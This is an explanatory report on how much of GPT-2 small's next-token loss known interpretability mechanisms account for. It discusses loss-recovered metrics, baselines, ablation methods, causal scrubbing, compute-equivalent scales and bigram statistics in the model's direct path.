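# How much of GPT-2 small's next-token loss is explained by known mechanisms

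## What is GPT-2 small, and what does its next-token loss measure?

GPT-2 small is a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. It is the smallest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues trained at the AI company OpenAI and described in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). Its average next-token loss summarises how well it predicts in a single number. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer the computations inside such models into something a person can follow. Over the past several years they have studied GPT-2 small about as closely as any language model, and they have found recognisable mechanisms in it. It is harder to settle how much of the model's predictive performance those mechanisms account for, because the answer depends on what the loss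 measures and on what counts as a mechanism.

GPT-2 small reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257, and can take in up to 1,024 tokens at once. OpenAI trained it on WebText, a collection of web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes). Radford and colleagues removed all Wikipedia pages, and the cleaned collection held slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes. OpenAI never released WebText, so researchers usually measure GPT-2 small's loss on an open imitation called OpenWebText. The difference between the two collections matters.

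### The parts and the running sum

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each contains 12 attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network), so the whole model has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. For every token position in the text the model keeps a list of 768 numbers, and all the parts communicate through that list. It begins as the token's embedding, a row that the model looks up in a large learned table, plus a second learned vector that encodes the position. Each attention layer and each MLP then takes the current list as input, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream, and stress that it does no processing of its own: it is simply the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added. Leaving aside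 some constant offsets, the list at the end is

$$x_{\text{final}} = \text{token embedding} + \text{position embedding} + \sum_{144\ \text{heads}} h(x) + \sum_{12\ \text{MLPs}} m(x)$$

To make a prediction, the model rescales this vector (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a table with one row per vocabulary token. This step, called unembedding, gives each of the 50,257 tokens a score, its logit. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. GPT-2 small uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, which zeromodels' *Run GPT-2 with Keras 3* lists as "a tied output head".

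A head moves information between positions. At position $i$ its output is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ determine how much the head draws from each earlier position $j$, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes from there and how it writes that into the sum at $i$. Two other matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, produce the weights by comparing the vector at $i$ with the vector at each $j$. Elhage and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore study which positions a head draws from separately from what it copies. Each head works in only 64 dimensions, while the sum has 768, so different heads can write to different parts of the sum without interfering.

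An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector to 3,072 values (its neurons), passes each through a non-linear function, and compresses the result back to 768 values. This lets it combine and transform the information that the attention heads have gathered at that position. The MLPs also hold most of the layers' parameters. Based on the model's dimensions, the 12 MLPs have about 57 million parameters, the attention layers about 28 million, and the shared embedding table about 39 million, for a total of roughly 124 million. Radford and colleagues reported 117 million, a figure that still circulates, but OpenAI later attributed it to a counting error.

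One route through the model skips every layer and takes the token's embedding straight to the unembedding. Elhage and colleagues call it the direct path and show that it can only affect bigram statistics, meaning which token tends to follow which, because it carries no information from earlier tokens. In their example, "Barack" raises the probability of "Obama". GPT-2 small uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so apart from the rescaling, this path must score "Obama" after "Barack" exactly as it scores "Barack" after "Obama", and the layers have to supply the asymmetry.

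The sum above can't be used to divide the model's performance among its heads and MLPs. The vectors add, but the loss is a non-linear function of the total, and later parts take earlier parts' output as their input, so the value of any one term depends on which others are present. To attribute a share of the performance to a part, researchers have to change or remove something and see what happens to the loss. They usually do this by ablation, which replaces a part's output with something uninformative.

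### A sentence scored token by token

The next-token loss of a text is the average, over its tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{token}_{t+1} \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_t)$$

The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A token that the model gave probability 1 costs nothing. Take the sentence "She poured the coffee into a cup." and suppose a model produced the following probabilities, which are invented for the illustration:

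| Next token | Probability | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| poured | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| the | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| coffee | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| into | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| a | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| cup | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| . | 0.4 | 0.92 |

The losses on the seven tokens add up to 17.3 nats, so the sentence's average loss is about 2.5 nats per token. Two of the tokens account for two thirds of the total. In real text, too, a few surprising words have high loss, while many function words and word endings have low loss. An average over thousands of documents doesn't show which kind of token a mechanism helps with.

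A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would have a loss of ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats, on every token. *nanoGPT*, a public codebase for training and evaluating models of this size, reports a much lower loss of 3.12 for OpenAI's released GPT-2 small weights on held-out OpenWebText. Since $e^{3.12}$ is about 23, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 23 tokens. Some papers report this exponentiated loss, called perplexity, instead of the loss itself, and they may calculate it per word rather than per token. Radford and colleagues' own benchmark results mix per-word and per-character units across datasets, and none of them can be compared with the 3.12 without conversion.

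### What remains, and what there is to explain

GPT-2 small's loss of 3.12 nats is the error that remains in its predictions, not the amount of its behaviour that nobody understands. Part of that error comes from unpredictability in the text itself. After "She poured the coffee into a", a writer could continue with "cup", "mug", "thermos" or "large", and no predictor could determine which.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the 3.12 is unavoidable in this way, but larger models give a rough upper limit. On the same OpenWebText data, *nanoGPT* gives losses of 2.84, 2.67 and 2.54 for the three larger GPT-2 models, the largest of which has about 1.56 billion parameters. A bigger model of the same design can therefore remove at least 0.58 nats of the small model's loss. This comparison slightly favors the big model if some OpenWebText pages were also in WebText, which seems likely given how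 both collections were made. Some of the loss also comes from the mismatch between WebText, which GPT-2 small was trained on, and OpenWebText. In *nanoGPT*, further training on OpenWebText lowered GPT-2 small's loss there to about 2.85 with no change in the model's size. Radford and colleagues observed that all four of their models still underfit WebText, with held-out performance still improving as training went on.

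An explanation of how GPT-2 small works should account for the drop in loss from a baseline, meaning some worse predictor, to the model's 3.12 nats. From a uniform guess, the drop is 10.82 − 3.12 = 7.70 nats. From a baseline that already uses the frequency of each token, the drop is much smaller, so the same mechanism explains a different percentage of it. A full and correct description of GPT-2 small, run as a predictor in its place, would reproduce the model's errors and so score 3.12 on this data, not zero. A score of 2.9 would be a sign that the description had departed from the model. When a paper reports that a mechanism explains 60% of the loss, the 60% is therefore a share of the drop from a baseline to the model's loss. The other 40% is performance that the model has and the explanation lacks, and it includes none of the text's own unpredictability.

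Where the loss is measured matters as much as the baseline. A well-known test case uses unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49% across 100,000 such sentences. That puts the average loss on the final token at 0.71 nats or slightly more, far below the 3.12 for ordinary web text. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, so nearly all of the remaining probability went to continuations that were neither name. A perfect explanation of how the model chooses between Mary and John would therefore explain only part of what it does at that token.

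### Why researchers keep returning to this model

GPT-2 small is an old model, and much of its appeal to researchers is that it is tiny by current standards. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer in the Mary-and-John task. Because the model has only 144 heads, they could come close to a brute-force search, checking every head, every pair, and all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads. Training a rough equivalent from scratch takes about four days on one eight-GPU machine, according to *nanoGPT*. Yet the model was trained on broad web text and handles ordinary English, which separates it from the toy networks of one or two attention-only layers that Elhage and colleagues reverse-engineered.

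The weights are also public, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* model page showed about 10 million downloads in one month in mid-2026. Wang and colleagues' map of the heads behind the Mary-and-John task gave later researchers a reference point. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) re-tested that map on altered prompts, and *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) traced the heads that complete three-letter acronyms. *MechRL* (2026) trained a system to search automatically for the parts of GPT-2 small responsible for twelve behaviours.

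Research has concentrated on GPT-2 small, but a percentage measured there may not hold even for another model with the same architecture. He et al. compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that shared a training recipe and differed from one another only in random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on the task, but by the paper's criterion GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer, while each of the others needed only two.

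### What counts as a known mechanism

In this report, a known mechanism is a computation that someone has both described and tested by intervening on the model's internals.

The description has to state what the parts compute, in terms a person could follow and in principle carry out. Wang and colleagues give this procedure for the Mary-and-John task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They assign the steps to particular heads. Some heads detect the repeated "John", others steer attention away from it, and a last group, called Name Mover Heads, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the end of the sentence. The full set of 26 heads, in seven classes, is called a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's parts and connections responsible for a behaviour.

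The intervention then tests whether the model works that way. Wang and colleagues replaced a head's output on the original sentence, along chosen routes, with its output on a matching sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. If the description is right, replacing the outputs of the parts it names should weaken that preference, while replacing the rest should have little effect. Behaviour alone can't show whether the description is right, because the models He and colleagues compared behave almost identically but use different numbers of heads.

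Some common kinds of evidence don't meet the definition of a known mechanism. N-gram statistics, which count how often each token follows a given short run of tokens, may predict much of what the model predicts without showing that the model does anything like a table lookup. Showing that requires finding the computation in the model, as Elhage and colleagues did for the direct path in their small models. An attention pattern that looks meaningful is only a hypothesis until someone changes it and measures the effect. A part of the model can also be important without anyone being able to describe what it does. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could not do the Mary-and-John task when they removed all the MLPs after the first layer. They didn't investigate further, so the contribution of those eleven MLPs isn't a known mechanism.

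The standard leaves room for disagreement over how much a description must cover. He and colleagues count three heads and Wang and colleagues count 26 for the same task in the same model, and both used interventions to find them. He and colleagues looked for the smallest group of heads whose activations, when copied from another prompt, make the model give that prompt's answer. Wang and colleagues looked for every head with a role in producing the answer, including a group that is normally idle and takes over only when the researchers disable the main Name Mover Heads.

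## How is the explained share of a loss calculated?

The explained share is calculated from three losses on the same text: the baseline's, the model's, and the explanation's when it is used to make the predictions.

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explanation}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}} \times 100\%$$

An explanation that predicts no better than the baseline scores 0%, and one that matches the model's loss scores 100%. The score is negative if the explanation predicts worse than the baseline. It is above 100% if the explanation predicts better than the model, which can happen if the explanation leaves out something that worsens the model's predictions on that text.

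Researchers can directly measure the loss of an explanation that predicts the next token, such as a bigram table. An explanation that names parts of the model, such as a group of attention heads, makes no predictions by itself. To measure its loss, researchers run the model with those parts intact and everything else ablated, or replace one part with a simplified substitute.

The formula can also be written as

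$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{explanation}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The numerator of this fraction is the error that the explanation leaves, in nats. The baseline appears only in the denominator, so a worse baseline raises the explained share even if the explanation stays the same.

### Losses to compare against

The losses of GPT-2 small (3.12) and a uniform guess (10.82) on OpenWebText are well established, but good measurements of the simple predictors in between are harder to find. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 34b* (Thomas, 2026) has the closest available, because it rebuilds GPT-2 one component at a time and records the loss at each step. The earliest version that predicts the next token has no attention heads or MLPs, so it has only the direct path from the current token and can learn only bigram statistics. It has about 77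 million parameters, 3% of the number in a full table of all 50,257 × 50,257 token pairs.

| Predictor | Loss (nats) | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10.82 | any |
| Current token only | 5.91 | Thomas's training text |
| Current token only, with layer normalisation | 5.73 | Thomas's training text |
| GPT-2 small | 3.50 | Thomas's test set |
| GPT-2 small | 3.12 | OpenWebText, held out |
| GPT-2 small after further training on OpenWebText | about 2.85 | OpenWebText |
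| GPT-2 medium | 2.84 | OpenWebText, held out |
| GPT-2 large | 2.67 | OpenWebText, held out |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.54 | OpenWebText, held out |

The OpenWebText figures come from *nanoGPT*. The two figures for a predictor that sees only the current token are training losses after a short run of 92 million tokens, and Thomas suspects that longer training would have lowered the 5.91. They are rough estimates of a bigram-type predictor's loss, and a proper bigram table could do somewhat better or worse.

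GPT-2 small appears twice with the same weights, with losses of 3.50 and 3.12 nats. The 0.38-nat difference comes from the choice of text and the details of the evaluation, and it is larger than the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium on OpenWebText. Taking a baseline from one paper and a model loss from another can therefore introduce an unnoticed error of that size.

### One bigram table at 69%, 47% and 0%

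The share of the model's performance that a bigram table explains depends on the baseline. In an example with made-up round numbers, the loss on a single text is 10.8 nats for a uniform guess, 7.6 for a unigram table (token frequencies with no context), 5.6 for a bigram table and 3.3 for the model.

| Baseline | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess (10.8) | (10.8 − 5.6) / (10.8 − 3.3) | 69% |
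| Unigram table (7.6) | (7.6 − 5.6) / (7.6 − 3.3) | 47% |
| Bigram table (5.6) | (5.6 − 5.6) / (5.6 − 3.3) | 0% |

The bigram table leaves an error of 2.3 nats in every row. Thomas's measurements give a similar answer for the uniform baseline. A predictor with a loss of 5.73 nats achieves about 69% of the drop from 10.82 to GPT-2 small's 3.50. This is only a rough check because it compares a training loss with a test loss.

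Each of these baselines is useful for a different question. With a uniform baseline, an explanation gets credit for capturing that "the" is a common token and "Barack" a rare one, which any predictor can learn from word counts. A unigram baseline removes this credit and leaves what the model gains by reading the context. A bigram baseline suits readers who already accept that the model has learned bigram statistics and want to know about everything else. A percentage can't be interpreted without its baseline, and reporting the error in nats as well takes only one more number.

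### A score of 72% that was worse than guessing

A baseline can also be so bad that beating it means very little. A clear example comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which tests an explanation by resampling everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and measuring how much of the loss is recovered. One of its test cases was a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to decide whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model had a loss of 0.0003 and 99.99% accuracy on random strings.

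For a baseline, Redwood shuffled the model's outputs among the strings, so that each string received the answer meant for some other string. This gave a loss of 4.30. The model is extremely confident, and a confident wrong answer costs a great deal. A far better predictor than this needs no model at all. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so someone who ignores the string and always answers "balanced with probability 26%" gets a loss of

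$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573$$

The most detailed explanation that Redwood tested, which combined its accounts of what two of the heads compute, recovered 72% of the loss measured from the shuffled baseline, but its loss was 1.22, more than twice that of the constant guess. The simpler explanations' scores also depend on the baseline. The losses in the upper two rows below are calculated from Redwood's separate figures for balanced and unbalanced strings, and the last column is calculated from the same numbers.

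| Explanation of the parenthesis checker | Loss | Recovered, from shuffled outputs | Recovered, from the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, each with one simple test | 0.53 | 88% | about 8% |
| The same, but two heads also check that the string opens with "(" | 0.30 | 93% | about 47% |
| The most detailed version | 1.22 | 72% | about −113% |

Redwood acknowledged the problem but still considered the explanation meaningful. Resampling leaves the model's outputs about as confident as before, so each mistake adds a lot to the scrubbed model's loss. The researchers expected that rescaling the outputs would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. In one of their intermediate results, a version with a loss of 0.56, barely better than the constant guess, classified 87% of strings correctly, whereas always answering "unbalanced" would get about 74%. So the explanation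 contained information about how the model sorts strings, but the 72% was a poor measure of how much. In the discussion under *Causal Scrubbing*, one author later wrote that he had been "pretty wrong to think that I knew what 'loss explained' means".

The same applies to language models, where a unigram table is the equivalent of the constant guess. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) warn that when a network is usually right and confident, even a poor hypothesis can recover nearly 100% of the loss against a baseline of swapped inputs. They suggest using the loss of a uniform guess or of the class frequencies as the baseline instead.

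### How the choice of ablation changes the answer

When an explanation concerns one part of a model, such as an attention head, the baseline is usually the model without that part. Later layers take that part's output as input, so researchers have to replace the output with another vector. There are four common choices.

- **Zero ablation** supplies a vector of zeros. A head's output may contain a constant component that the later layers rely on for every text, and zeroing it removes that as well as whatever the head worked out from this text.
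- **Mean ablation** supplies the part's average output over a dataset. This keeps the constant component, though the average may be a vector that no real text ever produces.
- **Resampling ablation** supplies the output that the part gave on another, randomly chosen text. The vector is realistic, but it carries information about the wrong text.
- **Optimal ablation** supplies the single constant vector that gives the lowest loss. Researchers find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

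*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, proposes optimal ablation and separates two ways in which ablation can hurt a model. Deletion is the loss of the information that the ablated part supplied. Spoofing is the damage from the replacement itself, which may lead later layers to treat the text as a different text, or put them in a state that never arose in training. Only the deletion effect measures what the part contributes. Zeros, the mean and a resampled output carry no information about the current text, so they delete just as much as the optimal constant does, and any extra loss they cause comes from spoofing.

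The proof that optimal ablation gives the smallest increase takes one line. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the part always outputs the vector $a$. Any ablation that ignores the current text draws its replacement $A$ from some distribution, so its expected loss is an average of values of $g$, and an average can't be lower than the minimum:

$$\min_a g(a) \le \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$$

The measured damage depends heavily on the ablation method. Li and Janson ablated GPT-2 small's heads and MLPs one at a time on the Mary-and-John prompts. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation.

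Suppose then that replacing a certain head with its best constant raises the loss by 0.10 nats, and that someone's description of the head, running in its place, leaves an error of 0.05 nats. At Li and Janson's median ratios, the same description would get these scores:

| Baseline | Loss increase when the head is removed | Loss recovered by the description |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.90 | 94% |
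| Resampling ablation | 0.56 | 91% |
| Mean ablation | 0.30 | 83% |
| Optimal ablation | 0.10 | 50% |

This is an illustration, since Li and Janson's ratios come from one narrow kind of prompt and measure how far the ablated model's predictions depart from the full model's, not next-token loss. But the same explanation will generally score higher against zero ablation than against optimal ablation, so 94% against zero ablation may reflect the same quality of explanation as 50% against optimal ablation.

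A harsher ablation can also lower the percentage. If the explanation is a list of heads, researchers test it by ablating every part that isn't on the list, so a harsher ablation raises the explanation's loss as well as the baseline's. Whether the percentage goes up or down depends on which rises more.

Resampling also requires choosing which other texts to draw from. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", with numbers from 0 to 100, to find out which heads use the number to predict the one after the hyphen. GPT-2 small normally gives an 88.1% probability that the continuation is a number. When they corrupted the input to one head (the seventh in layer 5, counting both from zero) with random noise, this fell to 82.5%. When they replaced that input with the one from another prompt of the same form, it stayed at 88.0%. They speculate,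 plausibly, that the head helps recognise that a number is present, whatever the number is. Every replacement prompt also contains a number, so swapping prompts would leave that signal in place. With all the heads altered at once, the probability dropped to 26.9% under noise and stayed at 88.1% under swapping. Both results are valid, but swapping isolates what depends on the particular number, because its baseline still contains everything the prompts have in common.

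The score can even depend on how many texts the pieces of an input are drawn from. For one part of the parenthesis explanation, Redwood's score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers made the hypothesis more specific, which should have made the test harder to pass. The more specific hypothesis let them draw different pieces of one input from different strings, which diluted stray evidence that had been pushing the model towards "unbalanced". Redwood didn't consider the higher score a real improvement.

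### Errors that cancel

The formula compares average losses, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model has a loss of 2.0 nats on one token and 4.0 on another, while an explanation has losses of 1.0 and 5.0. Both average 3.0 nats, so the explanation recovers 100% of the loss from any baseline, even though its loss is off by 1 nat on each token.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* showed this on synthetic examples with known correct explanations. Causal scrubbing gave some false explanations a perfect score because the scrubbed model's improvements on some inputs cancelled out its errors on others. Something similar happens in ordinary text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on OpenWebText and looked at its predictions on a newspaper article about a musician who played the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival.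 At the second "Newport", the model predicts "Folk" again because it has learned to copy what followed last time, which raises its loss on the actual next token, "Jazz". When the researchers disrupted part of the copying, the loss on "Jazz" went down. In an average over the article, this decrease offsets an increase in loss on some other token where copying would have been right.

To prevent such offsets, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the absolute difference between the two losses at each token before averaging:

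$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{explanation}} - L_{\text{model}}|}{\mathbb{E}\,|L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}|}$$

In the example with two tokens, the average absolute difference is 1.0 nat. If the baseline's losses on those tokens are 6.0 and 7.0, its average difference from the model is 3.5, and the explanation scores 71% instead of 100%. Under this measure, if an explanation predicts "Jazz" better than the model does, the difference between their losses still counts as error.

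The explained share still depends on the baseline when absolute values are used. In the same two-layer model, one hypothesis about a single head left an average error of 0.244 nats over all tokens and 0.219 on the tokens where copying from an earlier passage helps. These errors are nearly equal, but the explained shares are about 44% and 76%. The shares differ because each error is measured against the average change in loss from disabling the head, which is 0.432 nats over all tokens and 0.907 on the tokens where copying helps.

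Cancellation is sometimes useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a researcher studying where a model stores facts about animals, using questions such as "Which animal is bigger?" The model may favour the name of a common animal simply because the word is common, and the heads and MLPs behind that preference will show up in the measurements. If the dataset also includes questions about which animal is smaller, the preference helps on one question and hurts on the reversed one, so averaging before comparing removes its effect. An account of the whole next-token loss should keep that effect, because the preference for common words is part of what the model does.

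Even a token-by-token comparison of losses can miss differences, because two predictors can give the same probability to the token that actually came next and different probabilities to every other token in the vocabulary. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend comparing the full distributions with the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. But a percentage based on KL divergence isn't a share of the next-token loss and can't be converted into one.

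### Why shares from separate mechanisms don't add up

Shares of the loss recovered by different mechanisms can be added only if they were measured along a common sequence of mechanisms, because mechanisms overlap and depend on each other. For example, if one team finds that bigram statistics recover 60% of the loss and another separately finds that induction recovers 30%, the two together do not necessarily recover 90%.

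A bigram mechanism can predict the token "Obama" after "Barack". If the full name has already appeared in the document, induction can too, by finding the earlier "Barack" and copying what followed. If the loss on such tokens is 5.0 nats with neither mechanism, 2.2 with either one alone and 2.0 with both, then each mechanism alone recovers 2.8 nats of the 3.0-nat gap, or 93%, and the two shares sum to 187%. Removing either mechanism while keeping the other raises the loss by only 0.2 nats, or 7% of the gap, so the shares measured this way sum to 13%. Both calculations are correct, but neither sum equals the share of the gap that the two mechanisms explain together, which is 100%.

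The opposite happens when two parts work in sequence. In the simplest account of induction, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses those marks to find where to copy from. With only one head working, the model gains nothing from the repetition, so each head alone recovers 0% of the effect, but removing either head eliminates the whole effect, so each accounts for 100% when measured by removal.

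A set of parts can also be enough to produce a behaviour without including everything involved in it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with five identical heads that always vote the same way, in a model that follows the majority. Any three heads settle the result, so an explanation that names three and resamples the other two has no error. Each of the ten possible groups of three would score 100%, but none is a complete description, since the other two heads do the same work. The same thing can occur with heads that are merely correlated, if their combined output feeds into something that saturates, so that extra votes make little difference. A further complication in GPT-2 small is that some heads partly compensate when researchers disable others.

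One way to get shares that do add up is to introduce mechanisms in a fixed order and credit each with the further drop in loss it brings. With the illustrative figures from before, unigram frequencies take the loss from 10.8 to 7.6, a drop of 3.2 nats. Bigrams bring a further 2.0, and everything else in the model brings the last 2.3, for a total of 7.5. However, a mechanism's credit depends on its place in the order. Bigrams and induction can both predict "Obama", for example, so each gets less credit if the other is introduced first.

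### Restating a loss as training compute

Loss recovered gives every nat the same weight, but some nats take much less training to gain than others. Thomas's model that uses only the current token reduced the loss from 10.82 to 5.73 nats in about 16 minutes of training on one graphics card. His full GPT-2-sized model needed 37 hours on the same card to reach 3.42. The small model achieved 69% of the full model's improvement over a uniform guess in 0.7% of the training time.

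The compute-equivalent scale accounts for this by restating a loss as the amount of training compute at which an ordinary model would reach the same loss, usually as a fraction of the compute used to train the model under study. The conversion requires a reference curve, which is made by training a family of ordinary models with different amounts of compute and scoring them on the same text.

The four GPT-2 models can serve as a rough curve. The compute needed to train a transformer is approximately proportional to its number of parameters times the number of tokens it trains on. Assume that OpenAI trained all four on the same number of tokens, so that compute is proportional to size. Now imagine that someone replaces the insides of GPT-2 medium with a readable explanation, and that the result scores 3.12 on OpenWebText where GPT-2 medium itself scores 2.84. Measured from a uniform guess,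 the explanation recovers

$$\frac{10.82 - 3.12}{10.82 - 2.84} = 96\%$$

On the reference curve, a loss of 3.12 corresponds to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters compared with GPT-2 medium's 350 million. The explanation is therefore equivalent to 124/350, or about 35%, of GPT-2 medium's training compute. If it replaced GPT-2 XL and the loss was also 3.12, it would recover 93% of the loss and be equivalent to 8% of GPT-2 XL's training compute.

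The estimate for GPT-2 small is less certain because it requires extrapolating the curve below its smallest model. Between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, a loss difference of 0.28 nats corresponds to a factor of 2.8 in compute. Suppose an explanation of GPT-2 small recovers 95% of the loss difference between a uniform guess and the full model, which gives it a loss of about 3.5. If the same rate continues below GPT-2 small, that explanation matches a model with roughly a quarter of GPT-2 small's compute.

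This scale doesn't require choosing a baseline, but the result depends on which curve is used to convert loss into compute. *YuriiFormer* (2026), which tests modified transformer designs, reports a loss of 2.92 on OpenWebText for its small model after 14.75 billion training tokens, compared with 2.85 for *nanoGPT* after 294.9 billion. On the curve of GPT-2 models, this difference of 0.07 nats corresponds to about a quarter less compute. Between these two runs, it corresponds to a twentieth of the training tokens. The comparison is crude because the runs also differ in architecture and optimiser, as *YuriiFormer* cautions. But it illustrates that training a small model for longer, unlike making it bigger, lowers the loss very little once the model is close to its limit.

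The text matters here too. Further training on OpenWebText lowers GPT-2 small's loss to GPT-2 medium's level. On a curve drawn from the original GPT-2 models, GPT-2 small would then appear equivalent to a model trained with nearly three times its compute, but most of that apparent gain would come from adjusting to the new text.

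## How much of the loss do bigram and n-gram statistics account for?

Bigram and n-gram statistics are about the simplest regularities a next-token predictor can learn, so an account of GPT-2 small's loss should begin with them. Some researchers have searched the weights of language models for a bigram table. Others ignore the weights and compare a model's predictions with counts from its training text. Neither approach has yet measured the share of GPT-2 small's loss that these statistics explain, but together they give some idea of how much bigrams could contribute and of why the better-known n-gram percentages measure something other than this share.

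### The bigram table in a model with no layers

Elhage and colleagues begin with a transformer that has no layers at all. Only the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ remain, so the whole model is the product $W_U W_E$. If $e_a$ is the embedding of token $a$ and $u_b$ is the unembedding row of token $b$, the score of $b$ as the token after $a$ is

$$s_{ab} = u_b \cdot e_a$$

Nothing in this formula refers to any token before $a$, so the model has to make the same prediction after every "coffee". Its average loss splits up by current token:

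$$L = \sum_a P(a)\,\Big[\,H\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the frequencies in the text and $q$ is the model's predictions. The entropy term $H$ depends only on the text. The KL term is zero only if the model's predictions after $a$ equal the frequencies of the tokens that follow $a$, which are the entries for $a$ in the bigram table. Training therefore pushes $W_U W_E$ towards the logarithm of that table, up to a constant for each current token that the softmax removes.

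The fit can't be exact, because the model's width limits the rank of its log-probability matrix. *onóna* (2026), a proposal for giving language models two shared vocabulary tables instead of one, restates the general result that this rank is at most the width plus one. For GPT-2 small that is 769, while the full bigram table has 50,257 rows and columns.

When a model has many more tokens than dimensions, $W_U W_E$ can have large entries for bigrams the model hasn't learned. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies a one-layer transformer trained with 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. In its direct path, the largest weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Other paths outweigh this entry, and its effect on the predictions is about a thousandth of that of the most influential weights from "IN". GPT-2 small has about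 65 tokens per dimension, compared with 16 in the tiny model, so its $W_U W_E$ is probably no more reliable as a list of learned bigrams.

In a model with layers, the attention heads and MLPs also capture some bigram statistics, and Elhage and colleagues expect the direct path to represent the rest.

### One table doing two jobs

GPT-2 small's shared matrix adds a further problem, because it gives $b$ after $a$ and $a$ after $b$ the same score, $e_a \cdot e_b$. The probabilities can still differ, since the softmax divides by a different total $Z_a$ for each current token:

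$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\exp(e_a \cdot e_b)}{Z_a}$$

That freedom doesn't go very far. Take the loop of tokens "the end of the", which is ordinary English, and its reverse, "the of end the", which is not. Multiplying the three probabilities around either loop gives the same three exponentials on top and the same three totals underneath, so

$$p(\text{end} \mid \text{the})\;p(\text{of} \mid \text{end})\;p(\text{the} \mid \text{of}) = p(\text{of} \mid \text{the})\;p(\text{end} \mid \text{of})\;p(\text{the} \mid \text{end})$$

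If a model uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, with nothing in between, it must give any loop of tokens the same probability in both directions. Layer normalisation relaxes this constraint somewhat because it rescales each token's vector by its own factor, but the model still can't represent English bigrams properly.

A second difficulty is that the bare path tends to predict the same token again, such as "coffee" after "coffee", although text rarely repeats a token immediately. The score of a token after itself is $e_a \cdot e_a$, the squared length of its vector, and another token can score higher only if its vector is longer. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a close study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, mentions this tendency as a possible reason why the model has heads that lower the scores of tokens already in the text. The paper calls the idea speculative and notes that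 such heads also appear in models with separate embedding and unembedding tables.

Models with separate embedding and unembedding tables behave differently. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that in several such models a token's embedding and unembedding are nearly at right angles, so a token adds almost nothing to the score for its own repetition. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two-layer model also has separate tables. The predictor that Thomas trained on the current token alone apparently does too, since its 77 million parameters match two tables of 50,257 × 768. Its loss of 5.73 nats is therefore a reasonable estimate of a bigram table's loss, but not of the loss from GPT-2 small's direct path, which should be higher.

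### The first MLP steps in

GPT-2 small needs a component between the embedding and the unembedding that maps the current token to the tokens likely to follow it. Most of the evidence suggests that the first MLP does this. *Copy Suppression* defines an "effective embedding" as the output of the first MLP when attention is ablated and the current token is the MLP's only input. In several circuits, later parts of the model rely on this vector more than on the raw embedding to identify tokens.

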